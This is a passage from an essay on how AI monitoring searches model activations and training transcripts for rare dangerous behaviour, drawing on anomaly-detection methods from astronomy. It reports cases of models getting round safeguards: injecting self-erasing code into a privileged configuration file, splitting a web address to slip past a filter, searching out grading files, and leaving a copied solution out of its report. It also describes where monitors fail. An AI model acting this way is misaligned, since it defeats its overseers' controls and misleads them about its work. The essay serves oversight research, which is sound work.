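Mandersloot also points out that density methods have trouble learning from the analyst's answers. In He and Carbonell's basic method, a negative answer only widens the neighbourhood for the next comparison, and the program doesn't learn what made the item uninteresting.

### What the assumptions demand

He and Carbonell tested estimated frequencies that were wrong by up to 20%, and the errors did little harm. On the Abalone dataset, estimates that were 10% too low added just one query. For a dangerous feature, however, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the true frequency is one in 10 million and the analyst guesses one in 100,000, the program will look for clumps 100 times larger than the real one, and it will find them in common subjects.

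They also proved that, under certain conditions, the program will concentrate its queries on the region around the rare class, where each query has at least a one in three chance of success. One of the conditions concerns the number of items:

n ≥ log(3/δ) / (2c₁²p²)

Here δ is the accepted probability of failure, and c₁ is a lower limit on the density of the majority inside the rare region, relative to that of the rare class. Setting c₁ = 1 means that majority items are at least as common there as rare ones. With δ = 0.05 and a rare-class frequency of one in 100,000, n must be at least log(60)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 20 billion items, of which about 200,000 would belong to the rare class. At one in 12 million, the frequency threshold for the largest dictionary described earlier, the condition requires about 300 trillion items. A second condition gives nearly the same figures in high dimensions,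 whatever the value of c₁.

These conditions are sufficient for success but not necessary. For the smallest class in the Shuttle sample, the same formula gives a requirement of 1.2 million items, but the program succeeded with 4,515. The n required by the theorem's remaining condition grows so fast with the number of dimensions that Abalone, which has only seven, would need more than 10⁴⁶ items. The proof shows why the method can work, but it gives no useful estimate of how much data a search of a language model would need.

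### Features or activations?

To apply rare category detection to a language model, researchers have to decide what counts as an item. They could treat each feature's direction in the dictionary as one item. A dangerous concept may then be a single isolated item, like the Abalone classes that have only one member. If the concept has split into several narrower features, these might form a small cluster, but the eleven features for San Francisco, a harmless concept, might form one too.

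A more basic objection is that a dictionary is already a list of categories, and rare category detection would at best produce another. In the imaginary dictionary from earlier, 20 of the 12 million features are dangerous. Even a perfect method that showed the analyst a new category at every query would need about 600,000 queries per dangerous feature, the same as drawing features at random. Looking for rare classes quickly leads to the interesting ones when the data have seven or twenty classes, but in a large dictionary almost every feature is rare. The analyst needs a way to tell the program which rare categories matter, and astronomers' interactive searches are designed to learn this from the analyst's judgements.

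Recorded activations are a more promising pool to search. A concept that occurs on one token in 12 million would turn up about 100 times in 1.2 billion tokens. Those 100 activations could form a group that a search would find, even if the SAE's dictionary has no feature for the concept. Storage isn't a serious obstacle, because 1.2 billion activations take up about 10 terabytes at 4,000 numbers per activation and two bytes per number.

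Interleave would be hard to use at this scale. Fully describing the shape of one bell-shaped cloud in 4,000 dimensions takes about 8 million numbers, so a separate cloud for each of 12 million concepts would take about 10¹⁴. Simpler components need fewer numbers, and Pelleg and Moore used some in their artificial tests, but none of their data sets had more than 20 classes.

Collecting the right activations is a further problem. A backdoor, for example, makes a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), any reasonable collection of harmless prompts will almost certainly contain none of the triggers. In that case, the rare category has no members among the activations, and no ranking can find it.

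### Would the activations form a cluster?

Density methods work only if members of the same category are noticeably closer to each other than to everything else. This can fail in thousands of dimensions, because distances between random points become nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between points drawn from a standard bell-shaped distribution. In 300 dimensions, no distance was below 20 and most were around 25. Distances between such points typically vary by about 42% of the average in three dimensions, 4% in 300 and 1% in 4,000.

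In 4,000 dimensions, counting the neighbours within a fixed radius becomes very unstable. Making the radius 1% longer multiplies the enclosed volume by about 2 × 10¹⁷, so a slightly wrong radius may take in almost no points or almost all of them. A few points, called hubs, also become the nearest neighbours of many others without being meaningfully similar to them. A hub could have a high neighbour count, so a density method might show the analyst one hub after another.

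The numbers in real activations are not independent, so their distances may vary more than this. But superposition also makes it hard to find a rare feature by distance. Suppose every activation is the sum of 300 perpendicular features, each with a value of 1. Two activations with no feature in common are √600, or about 24.49, apart. Two that share one rare, dangerous feature are √598, or about 24.45, apart, which is less than 0.2% closer.

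Texts about the same dangerous subject would share other features too, such as those for biology or laboratory instructions. If two activations have 60 features in common, the distance between them falls to √480, or about 21.9. This 11% drop is easier to detect, but harmless biology texts share most of the same features, so the dangerous texts would probably lie within a much larger harmless cluster.

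One possible remedy is to subtract the SAE's reconstruction from each activation and search the remainder. This removes many common features while keeping a concept the SAE failed to learn. But it would help only a little if the remainder still held 35% of the variance, the upper limit for the largest dictionaries described earlier. In the same toy calculation, two remainders that share the rare feature would be about 0.5% closer than two that don't. Averaging activations over a sentence or conversation might help more with concepts that persist over many tokens, but it would dilute concepts that appear on only one.

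According to *Watch the Weights* (2025), unsupervised clustering of activations struggles to isolate anomalous behaviour when the behaviour is rare. A rare concept might still form a tight cluster, but a search that depends on such clusters isn't guaranteed to find one.

### The closest tests on language models

No published study appears to have used the methods of Pelleg and Moore or He and Carbonell to look for dangerous concepts in a language model's activations. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) ran the closest test in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned someone like "Bob". They then fitted anomaly detectors to activations from easy Alice questions and tested them on harder questions of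 both kinds, with new names so that the detectors couldn't rely on familiar ones.

One of the detectors was the local outlier factor, which flags a point when the density around it is unusually low compared with the density around its neighbours. The method of He and Carbonell makes a similar comparison but looks for points in unusually crowded places. Johnston and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Bob example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice example. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. The local outlier factor averaged 0.846 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

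Results varied widely between subjects. Many detectors were close to perfect on arithmetic. For Llama, the average over all detectors was 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, although the model had learned to give the two kinds of answer. Different detectors also tended to fail on the same subjects. The local outlier factor's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a much simpler detector that measures distance from the average trusted activation, so information about local density seems to have added little.

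The test was also much easier than a search for a rare category, because the researchers had a set of trusted examples and the anomalies were not rare. An AUROC of 0.846 means that, on average, 15.4% of normal items rank above an anomalous one. With one anomaly among 100,000 normal items, an analyst working down the ranking would check about 15,400 normal items on average before reaching it, compared with about 50,000 in random order.

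*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) shows that local density can be informative in hundreds of dimensions if there is a clean reference for comparison. Its method, SPARKER, uses a handful of bell-shaped bumps to estimate where a sample contains more items than the reference. The bumps start wide and gradually narrow while pushing each other apart, so they settle on different regions.

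In one test, the researchers mixed lines written by a language model into samples of 1,000 lines of Dante's *Divine Comedy*. A separate network turned each line into a list of 384 numbers. When 5% of the lines were artificial, SPARKER almost always detected their presence, while the rival methods did so at most a fifth as often. The bumps also helped identify the cause, since many of the artificial lines began with one of two stock phrases. This is encouraging for finding behaviour that leaves repetitive traces. But 5% is 5,000 times as common as one in 100,000, and the numbers came from a network for comparing sentences, not from inside the model that wrote the lines.

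### Starting from a few known examples

Rare categories are much easier to find with a few examples. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) uses an example of each sense of a word to search for rare senses in a language model's representations. Standard methods needed far more samples to find them. How much the example helped depended on its quality. It led to the rare senses of "goal" quickly and to those of "manual" more slowly. This is probably the most direct evidence that members of a rare category can be close together inside a language model, although a sense of a chosen word is a far narrower target than concealment or weapons knowledge.

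*Rare geometries* (2019) distinguishes a rare class by the number of dimensions in which its members vary locally, instead of by density. In a data set of blocks from printed pages, horizontal lines varied in only one or two dimensions, while text varied in at least three. Eight to ten labelled members of the rare class were enough for reasonable results, though a single atypical example among them could make the results worse.

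Searching from examples also scales well. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, consider only the nearest neighbours of labelled items instead of scoring the whole collection in every round. On image collections, including one of 10 billion images, this gave similar recall and precision to a full search and reduced the computation needed for selection by a factor of up to 1,000. A collection of activations from billions of tokens would be about as large as the largest of these.

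An analyst who picks only the nearest neighbours of known rare examples may keep seeing the same thing. *SIMILAR* (Kothawade, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2021) instead chooses batches of items that resemble the known rare examples but differ from each other. Image classifiers trained on these items were about 5 to 18% more accurate than those trained on items chosen by earlier methods. Accuracy measures the search only indirectly, because it doesn't give the number of queries per find.

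None of these methods helps with a danger that nobody has thought of. *Active Data Discovery* (Kothawade, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a two-phase search. The program first shows the analyst varied items unlike any known class. When a round brings up no new class, it switches to items that resemble the unknown ones found so far. Accuracy on the initially unknown classes was about 10 to 15% higher than with the best competing method, again on images.

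On a language model, the first phase would have to search among the millions of harmless rare categories. It might work better within a narrower pool, such as activations from conversations about biology or from tasks in which the model could gain by deceiving someone. To choose the pool, the analyst would have to suspect the general area of the danger, but would not need an example of it. Each query would also take longer than in the image tests, where a person can name the class of a picture at a glance. An activation is hard to interpret without the surrounding text, and one transcript is often not enough to tell whether a model is deceiving anyone.

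## What can astronomers' anomaly searches teach?

Astronomers also have far more objects than experts can look at. The ten-year survey at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will catalogue about 20 billion galaxies, and the telescope will detect more than 10 million changes in the sky every night, according to *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026). At one minute per change, a person would need 19 years of nonstop work to review a single night's changes.

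Ranking objects by how odd they look helps only a little, because most of the oddest are satellite trails, faulty pixels or rare objects that astronomers already understand, as in Pelleg and Moore's example. Checking a candidate properly can also require scarce telescope time to record its spectrum. Astronomers have therefore built searches that learn from each expert judgement which kinds of anomaly to show next.

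### Isolating items with random cuts

Many of these searches start with an isolation forest, a method based on how easily an unusual item can be separated from the rest. The program takes a random sample of items, picks one measurement at random and splits the sample in two at a random value. It keeps splitting the pieces the same way until every item is alone. These splits form a tree, and an item's path length is the number of splits it took to isolate it. The program builds many trees from different samples and gives the highest anomaly scores to the items with the shortest paths.

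Suppose eleven ordinary items lie at the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a stray lies at 100. The first cut falls at a random point between 0 and 100, so it isolates the stray 90% of the time. The ordinary items then need about four more cuts each on average. The method is fast because it doesn't compare every pair of items or fit a model of the normal ones. But it also isolates artifacts such as satellite trails in few cuts.

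### Reweighting the forest after each answer

Active anomaly discovery adjusts the forest to the expert's answers. Each tree divides the data into final cells, called leaves, and every leaf in the forest has a weight. An item's score is w·z, where w is the list of weights and z records the leaves in which the item landed. All weights are equal at first. The expert looks at the item with the highest score. If it is a true anomaly, the program leaves the weights alone and shows the next item. If it isn't, the program looks for new weights that reduce these penalties:

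max(0, q − w·z) for each confirmed anomaly

max(0, w·z − q) for each item judged ordinary

Here q is a threshold, such as the score that separates the top 2% of items from the rest. The program averages the penalties within each group and adds ‖w − w₀‖², which keeps the weights close to their starting values w₀. The full formula also includes the same penalties with q replaced by the threshold item's score under the new weights. If q is 0.9 and the expert rejects a satellite trail that scored 1.2, the penalty is 0.3. Lowering the weights of that trail's leaves reduces the penalty and also lowers the scores of other trails in the same leaves before anyone has looked at them.

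Ishida, Kornilov and colleagues (2019), in *Active Anomaly Detection for time-domain discoveries*, tested this on 1,999 objects from a public supernova catalogue, each described by 374 numbers derived from its changing brightness. Two supernova specialists who had not worked on the method examined the top 40 candidates, or 2% of the data. Active anomaly discovery found 11 true anomalies, while the unadjusted isolation forest found 6 and random selection found 2.

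A difference of five objects in one small data set is weak evidence. The two lists also contain different kinds of objects, and only one anomaly appears in both. Five of the active search's 11 finds belong to a single known subtype of faint, red supernova, and its list includes none of the three exceptionally bright supernovae that the static forest found. Another of the 11 is a common type of supernova that looked odd because its catalogue entry contained wrong measurements.

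The same pattern appeared in a test on 7,223 simulated objects, about 4% of them anomalous. Among 145 candidates, the active search found 117 anomalies and the static forest found 11. But 112 of those 117 came from one class, and the active search found only five members of another class, while the static forest found seven. When the researchers counted only that second class as anomalous, the active search found 11 members. The active search adapts well to what the expert wants, but it can find a narrower range of anomalies as a result.

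### Rating how interesting an anomaly is

With the free program Astronomaly, an expert can rate objects from 0 to 5. Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, describe how it works. The program first reduces each object to a short list of measurements. (Astronomers call these features, but they describe the object, such as the shape of a galaxy.) An isolation forest or another detector then gives each object an anomaly score S, and the expert rates some of the objects near the top. From these ratings, a second algorithm predicts a rating U for every other object. The final score combines the two:

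Ŝ = S · tanh(δ − 1 + arctanh(Ũ))

Ũ = 0.1 + 0.85 · U/5

δ = exp(d/d₀)

The function tanh levels off just below 1, and arctanh is its inverse. Here d is the distance from the object to the nearest rated one, and d₀ is the average of these distances.

For an object that the expert has rated, d is 0 and δ is 1, so the formula reduces to S · Ũ. If S is 4, a rating of 0 lowers the score to 0.4, while a rating of 5 leaves it at 3.8. An unrated object with the same S and a predicted rating of 0 also gets 3.8 if it lies at the average distance from a rated one. Predicted ratings therefore have a large effect only close to objects the expert has rated, and elsewhere the score stays near the original anomaly score. Since tanh is always below 1, good ratings can never raise an object's score above S, so an interesting object that looks normal can move up the list only when others move down.

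Lochner and Bassett tested the program on 61,578 galaxies that volunteers had classified for the Galaxy Zoo project. They counted 924 galaxies as anomalies because more than 90% of volunteers had called them odd, and they used the volunteers' answers as ratings for the 200 highest-ranked galaxies. This roughly doubled the number of anomalies among the first 100 galaxies on the list. High recall required looking through many more galaxies. A user would have to go through the first 10% of the list, or about 6,200 galaxies, to see 60% of the galaxies in a separate catalogue of mergers. The measurements described only shape, so the search would have missed "green peas", a rare type of galaxy that stands out by its colour.

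Astronomaly has since led to the discovery of SAURON, a ring-shaped radio source in data from the MeerKAT telescope in South Africa. Lochner writes that it resembles no known source and may be the remnant of a merger between supermassive black holes.

### When unusual objects sit in the crowd

Later work found that anomaly detectors can miss rare objects when a neural network learns the measurements. When Lochner's group used hand-designed measurements, odd galaxies mostly lay at the edge of the data, where a detector could find them. Learned measurements grouped the odd galaxies together better, but the groups lay deep among the ordinary galaxies. *A targeted machine learning approach for detecting diffuse radio emission with Astronomaly* (2026) likewise reports that learned measurements produce fairly uniform spaces in which ordinary anomaly detection often misses rare sources. A language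 model's activations are also learned, so the same could easily happen there.

*Astronomaly Protege* (2024) therefore drops the anomaly score and predicts interest directly from a small number of ratings. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program mostly shows objects with high predicted interest, plus some whose predictions are very uncertain. PineForest, another recent method, keeps the isolation forest but replaces trees that poorly separate the expert's anomalies from ordinary objects.

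Sreejith and Nichol (2026, *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*) gave all three programs 100 labels each on two data sets. The first contained 430,431 records of changing brightness, in which they looked for variable stars. The second contained 283,354 galaxy images from the Euclid space telescope, in which they looked for merging or disturbed galaxies.

| Program | Variable stars found | Merging or disturbed galaxies found |
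|---|---|---|
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

Protege did best on one data set and worst on the other, so a program that does well on one kind of data may do badly on another. In the search for variable stars, 54 of Astronomaly's first 100 objects were artefacts (faults in the data), as were 97 of the next 100 it recommended. Its scoring rule may be part of the reason, since a bad rating lowers the scores of nearby objects only. Both targets were fairly common, so the test measured how quickly the programs learn a preference more than how well they find something rare.

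In a later, larger search, one of the researchers labelled 10,000 Euclid images, first with Protege and then with PineForest. The search found 799 unusual objects, or one per 12.5 images. They included 29 confirmed or possible gravitational lenses, in which a galaxy's gravity bends the light of a more distant one. All 12 convincing lenses were already known, but nine of the less convincing candidates were missing from the published Euclid lens catalogues that the researchers checked. That is about one new candidate per 1,100 images.

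Two other searches used data from the Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), an older survey in California, to prepare for Rubin. *What ZTF Saw Where Rubin Looked* (2025) reports a PineForest search of four fields that Rubin's test camera had also observed. People inspected 400 candidates from that search. *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (2026) describes several neural networks that look for anomalies in ZTF's live alerts. Moving these networks to Rubin would require a new training set built from Rubin's early alerts. An anomaly detector built for one language model would probably need similar retraining for another.

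### Anomaly scores on language models

Researchers have tested several anomaly scores on language models, but without the rounds of expert ratings. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a version of this idea called mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. The model may predict an intact diamond because the diamond will be there, or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so a detector has to identify tampering from the unusual way the model arrived at the prediction.

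Johnston and colleagues' test grew out of earlier work by the research group EleutherAI, in which every prompt named either "Alice" or "Bob". EleutherAI's *mad research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95, but the fixed names had probably helped the detectors, and the version with varied names was harder. Its *mad research update 2* called the results on Llama 3.1 8B discouraging and linked them to a smaller distance between the average Alice and Bob activations. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* found that methods estimating how the model's internal parts affected its answer also did not consistently beat plain activation scores.

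Two other results from Johnston and colleagues bear on the choice of candidate pool. On Llama, counting the SAE features that were active on a test example but on none of the trusted ones gave an AUROC of 0.737, while a distance score on the raw activations gave 0.741, so the SAE brought no advantage. Scoring a whole batch of test examples together worked better than scoring them one at a time, with an AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. A search of stored activations could use batch scoring because it doesn't have to raise an alarm immediately.

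Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured detection at a fixed false alarm rate. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from those of safe conversations:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

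Here x is the new activation, μ is the average safe activation and Σ describes how safe activations vary. If safe activations typically vary by 10 in one direction and by 1 in another, a shift of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. The table gives the share of failures detected when 1% of ordinary safe conversations set off a false alarm.

| Failure | Guard model alone | With distance score |
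|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The distance score helped with every kind of failure, but the combined system still missed more than 90% of cases for three kinds. Even a 1% false alarm rate is high for rare behaviour. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a failure and the system caught 38.1% of them, an analyst would read about 2,600 false alarms for each failure it caught.

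Anomaly scores work better with a second model for comparison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* trains a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518 groups of prompts, even though none of its prompts expressed the obsession that triggered the behaviour.

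All eight models with backdoors gave clear signals when the real trigger was present, but neither of the two groups relevant to political censorship in a DeepSeek model reached the top ten. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and they don't expect the method to find an arbitrary string of characters, which has no related prompts that would reveal it. *Watch the Weights* reports better figures for a method based on how finetuning changed a model's weights. That method flagged 93 to 100% of backdoor uses with under 1% false alarms, while a simple comparison of activations gave inconsistent results.

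### Survey habits worth copying

Astronomers keep track of uninteresting anomalies so that they don't have to reject them repeatedly. Before their Euclid search, Sreejith and Nichol labelled the 5% of images with the highest anomaly scores, trained a classifier to recognise artefacts and removed 43,288 images, or 13% of the total. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a similar approach could work for language models. Their combined system flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations, but only 7.6% after they added 20 harmless Swahili examples to the distance score's reference data. Average detection across all the unsafe test sets, which include one of a familiar kind as well as the seven failures, stayed at 44.8%. The test included no harmful Swahili conversations, so the added examples might also make the system miss those.

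Checking a candidate with a second instrument can expose mistakes that the first would repeat. One gravitational lens candidate in the Euclid search looked plausible in images, but other researchers' distance measurements and modelling suggested that it was two unrelated galaxies that happen to line up. For a language model, the second instrument could be another dictionary or the model's own neurons, followed by steering or ablation. Rereading the texts that made a feature look suspicious is a weaker check.

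A discovery log should record the rejected candidates and the search settings as well as the finds. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Anomaly Detection with Astronomaly* (Lochner and Bassett, 2022) describes a program that saves ratings between sessions and logs changes to each stage of the analysis. Researchers can then reuse old ratings, though these don't always help. When Sreejith and Nichol started new image searches with 100 labels from earlier searches, PineForest found 54 to 62 target galaxies instead of 70.

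After finding one anomaly, an analyst can search old data for similar items. Sreejith and Nichol gave Protege 15 known RR Lyrae stars, a type of pulsating star, and then labelled another 100 objects. The median rank of 50 other RR Lyrae stars improved from 1,199 to about 35, out of 430,431 objects. Interpretability researchers could do the same after confirming a dangerous feature, if they had kept the earlier activations or could recompute them from saved transcripts.

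### Dangerous features that look ordinary

An anomaly score measures how poorly an item fits the rest, so it can miss a dangerous feature that fits well. Features for secrecy are active on ordinary novels, and a false claim that a tool worked can look much like a true one. Feng and colleagues found that activations from sycophantic and controlling conversations lay largely along the same line as those from familiar safe and unsafe ones, which probably explains why the distance score added little for those conversations. Starting from suspicious behaviour, as Anthropic does when it filters transcripts, avoids this problem only if the behaviour has already occurred.

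Expert ratings partly make up for this, but they also steer the search towards what the expert already finds interesting. Lochner argues that astronomers should accept that discovery is subjective and let programs learn what interests each user. That is reasonable when the harm from searching too narrowly is a missed galaxy. But an analyst who rates every sign of lying highly may teach the program to overlook a feature for quietly weakening security checks, and nobody could tell from the list of finds that it was missing.

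Using some queries on random items would hardly help, because dangerous features are so rare. Separate searches with different scores and experts are more promising, since they are less likely to miss the same features. In the supernova study, the active search found 11 anomalies, and the static forest found five that the active search had missed.

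## How are features used to search a model's transcripts during training?

If researchers already know roughly what some features respond to, they can search with those features instead of relying on oddness. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used such features to choose which of the model's transcripts people should read. The company describes the method, which it had never before applied at this scale, in the April 2026 system card.

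The transcripts came from post-training, in which a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. That can include cheating, so it is useful to notice cheating early.

### From a list of concepts to a reading list

Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It also listed concepts to look for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and evaluation awareness (signs that the model represents its situation as a test).

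To find features for each concept, an automated pipeline built pairs of similar texts, only one of which involved the concept. Anthropic later published some such pairs for a different measurement. In one pair, both prompts describe the assistant as writing code, but only one mentions that the code will be graded for correctness.

Comparing the paired texts removes whatever they share. Suppose a feature for computer code averages 4.0 on both sides of the pairs, while a feature for cheating averages 2.5 on the texts with cheating and 0.1 on the others. Ranking by activity would put the code feature first, but ranking by the difference puts the cheating feature first, with 2.4 against 0. However, any accidental difference between the two sides also affects the ranking. If the texts with cheating contain more dialogue, features for dialogue will rank high too. The Google DeepMind team's harmful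 and harmless prompts had a similar problem, because they accidentally differed in formatting.

Anthropic added features that its researchers had noticed while investigating individual transcripts. In one investigation, an earlier version of the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it injected code into a configuration file that ran with higher privileges. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active at key steps of the exploit, although the comment gave a plausible technical reason that a reader might have accepted. Researchers who find such features active in one transcript can then search other transcripts for them.

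The program then gives each transcript a score for each feature, which is the feature's highest value on any token:

mⱼ = max fⱼ(xₜ), over all tokens t in the transcript

Here xₜ is the activation at token t and fⱼ is the value of feature j. The program flags the transcript if mⱼ is above the 99th percentile of a calibration set, a separate collection of transcripts used to establish which values are normal. Because the set is separate, the program can flag far more than 1% of a batch in which the model cheats a lot. But if the calibration set contains a lot of cheating, the threshold will be too high to catch mild cases.

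Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into clusters. The pipeline drops clusters where a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction about it. From the rest, it keeps those that show notable or concerning behaviour, and people read the worst ones.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems the search exposed, but it never used the feature values as a training signal. Rewarding low values could teach the model to misbehave without activating those features, which would make them useless for monitoring.

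### Three published finds

In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for anything related to how its task would be scored and found files that specified the grading criteria. A feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search. The commands in the transcript show what the model did, but Anthropic's account leaves open whether the model used the criteria and whether the feature reflected a plan to manipulate the score. The feature was mainly useful for drawing attention to the transcript.

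Another task required the model to work in a web browser. It concluded that its tools weren't enough and looked for a way to run shell commands, which control a computer directly. It then ran them from the computer's application finder. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active as the model considered and carried out the workaround. Anthropic describes this as circumventing restrictions, but it's less clear whether the model represented the shell as forbidden or only as missing from its tools. Two active features are only slightly stronger evidence than one here, because both come from the same SAE and may respond to the same words.

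In the most informative find, a coding task involved deleting files, but the training environment accidentally lacked the deletion tool. The model decided to empty the files instead, and while it was considering this, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so someone checking only the code would probably have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic is concerned that rewarding such an episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it represents as moral, and that the model could then do the same in other situations.

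It is unknown whether training on this episode had any such effect. The feature might respond to any awkward workaround, so its activation doesn't show that the model judged the act to be wrong, let alone that it felt guilty. The search still exposed a real bug that developers could fix.

Anthropic chose these three episodes from many more. They show that the search can find things worth knowing, but the published description gives no error rates or counts of transcripts or features, so readers can't calculate the search's precision or recall.

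### What the search favours and what it misses

The list of concepts limits the search most. A feature for quietly weakening security checks might exist in the dictionary, but the search will miss it unless someone lists the concept or comes across the feature in another investigation. The search is also limited because the SAE came from a single snapshot of the model, which kept changing during training. Anthropic found that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a feature chosen at one point may be less informative later.

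Taking the maximum favours brief, strong activity. If a transcript has 10,000 tokens and a feature reaches a value of 8 on five of them and 0 on the rest, its average is only 0.004, but its maximum is 8. The maximum is therefore suited to finding a single deceptive sentence in a long task. A feature with a value of 1 on every token has a far higher average, but a threshold of 5 on the maximum would miss it. A model that slants its advice slightly throughout a conversation could produce this pattern.

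Long transcripts also have more chances to cross the threshold. Suppose each token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing it for harmless reasons. The program would flag about 1% of harmless transcripts with 10,000 tokens, but 9.5% of those with 100,000. Separate thresholds for short and long transcripts would correct for this.

Monitoring many features can also flag too many transcripts for people to read. Suppose there are 100 features and each independently flags 1% of ordinary transcripts. Then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of those transcripts would get at least one flag. Out of 100,000 transcripts, a person would have to read about 63,000, which would take about 5,250 hours at five minutes each. Real features overlap, so the true number would be lower, but it could still be far too many to read. A stricter threshold would reduce the number of flags but make dangerous transcripts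 harder to catch. To flag only about 1% of transcripts overall, each of the 100 features could flag just 0.01%, so a dangerous transcript would have to score higher than 99.99% of ordinary ones on at least one feature.

Clustering avoids this trade-off by letting people reject thousands of similar transcripts at once, but it can hide a rare case inside a common category. If 500 transcripts contain stories about betrayal and one contains a real deception presented as a story, Claude might put all 501 in the same cluster, and the pipeline would drop the real deception with the rest. Pelleg and Moore designed their interleave rule for this situation. A similar precaution would be to read the few transcripts that fit worst in each rejected cluster.

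Using Claude to filter Claude's transcripts might also introduce bias. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which Claude models graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave slightly more lenient scores when researchers told it that the transcript came from Claude rather than from another company's model. The difference was 0.1 points out of 10, which is too small to explain many missed cases, but it would affect borderline transcripts the most.

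### From SAE features to probes and written descriptions

By June 2026, Anthropic had replaced the SAE features with trained probes in its monitoring of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. The probes covered similar concerns, including dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and evaluation awareness. This fits the DeepMind team's finding that probes are better than SAE features at detecting concepts people have already defined.

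Anthropic also ran the probes on every transcript for most of post-training, instead of on periodic samples. This is probably the more important change for rare behaviour. If ten transcripts in a million contain misconduct, a random 1% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

Claude again clustered and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most concerning ones. A Claude-based investigator then examined concerning transcripts with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary language. Anthropic told the investigator to look for places where the descriptions conflicted with the model's stated reasoning. The investigator also received misaligned transcripts from other sources, such as simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

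In one of these simulations, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments that the filter wouldn't match. The tool's descriptions called this a trick to get past the filter. Most programmers would find the split address suspicious even without the descriptions, but the descriptions made the innocent explanation less believable.

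Some probes caught problems unrelated to their names. A probe for boredom flagged a coding task in which the model found the finished solution in the project's history, used it and didn't mention it in its final report. The task didn't forbid this, but the descriptions suggested that the model was presenting its choice as good engineering to satisfy a grader. A probe for resignation flagged a long programming session that ended after tiredness had come up repeatedly in the descriptions. A broad list of concepts can therefore turn up, though only by luck, some dangers that nobody listed.

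The descriptions are weak evidence on their own. In a simulated ritual about giving up its safety training, the model calmly declined to consent to retraining and said it would not sabotage anything. The descriptions of the same tokens mentioned sabotage and called the company an adversary. Anthropic cautioned that these descriptions may reflect the subject of the conversation rather than ideas the model had adopted. An investigator looking for mismatches between the descriptions and the model's words will sometimes find false ones.

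Ordinary transcripts give some idea of how often this happens. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied an earlier form of the tool to about 2,700 of the model's turns in real coding sessions. Only seven turns (0.3%) had descriptions suggesting that the model thought it was being tested. In simulated audits, 7.6% of turns showed some form of this awareness, which the model mostly didn't mention. False descriptions of this kind were therefore rare in ordinary coding, but they could be more common in conversations about high-stakes subjects.

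The June system card also reports that Anthropic could not use SAEs to measure how often the model represented a grader during coding tasks in training. The researchers suspect that their dictionaries lack the features or that their way of interpreting features is inadequate, and they link both possibilities to the concept being a combination of simpler ones. They used the natural language autoencoder instead. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, described their activations with the autoencoder and had Claude judge the descriptions in context. Awareness of a grader became more common during training in tasks where the grader was easier to exploit, and it usually didn't appear in the model's text. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer cases. Probes also gave higher scores to the transcripts that the descriptions had marked as aware.

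This is the candidate pool problem in a current model, though the concept was common enough to measure in other ways. Anthropic suggests training SAEs on more targeted text, similar to what Muhamed and colleagues did for physics and toxic language.

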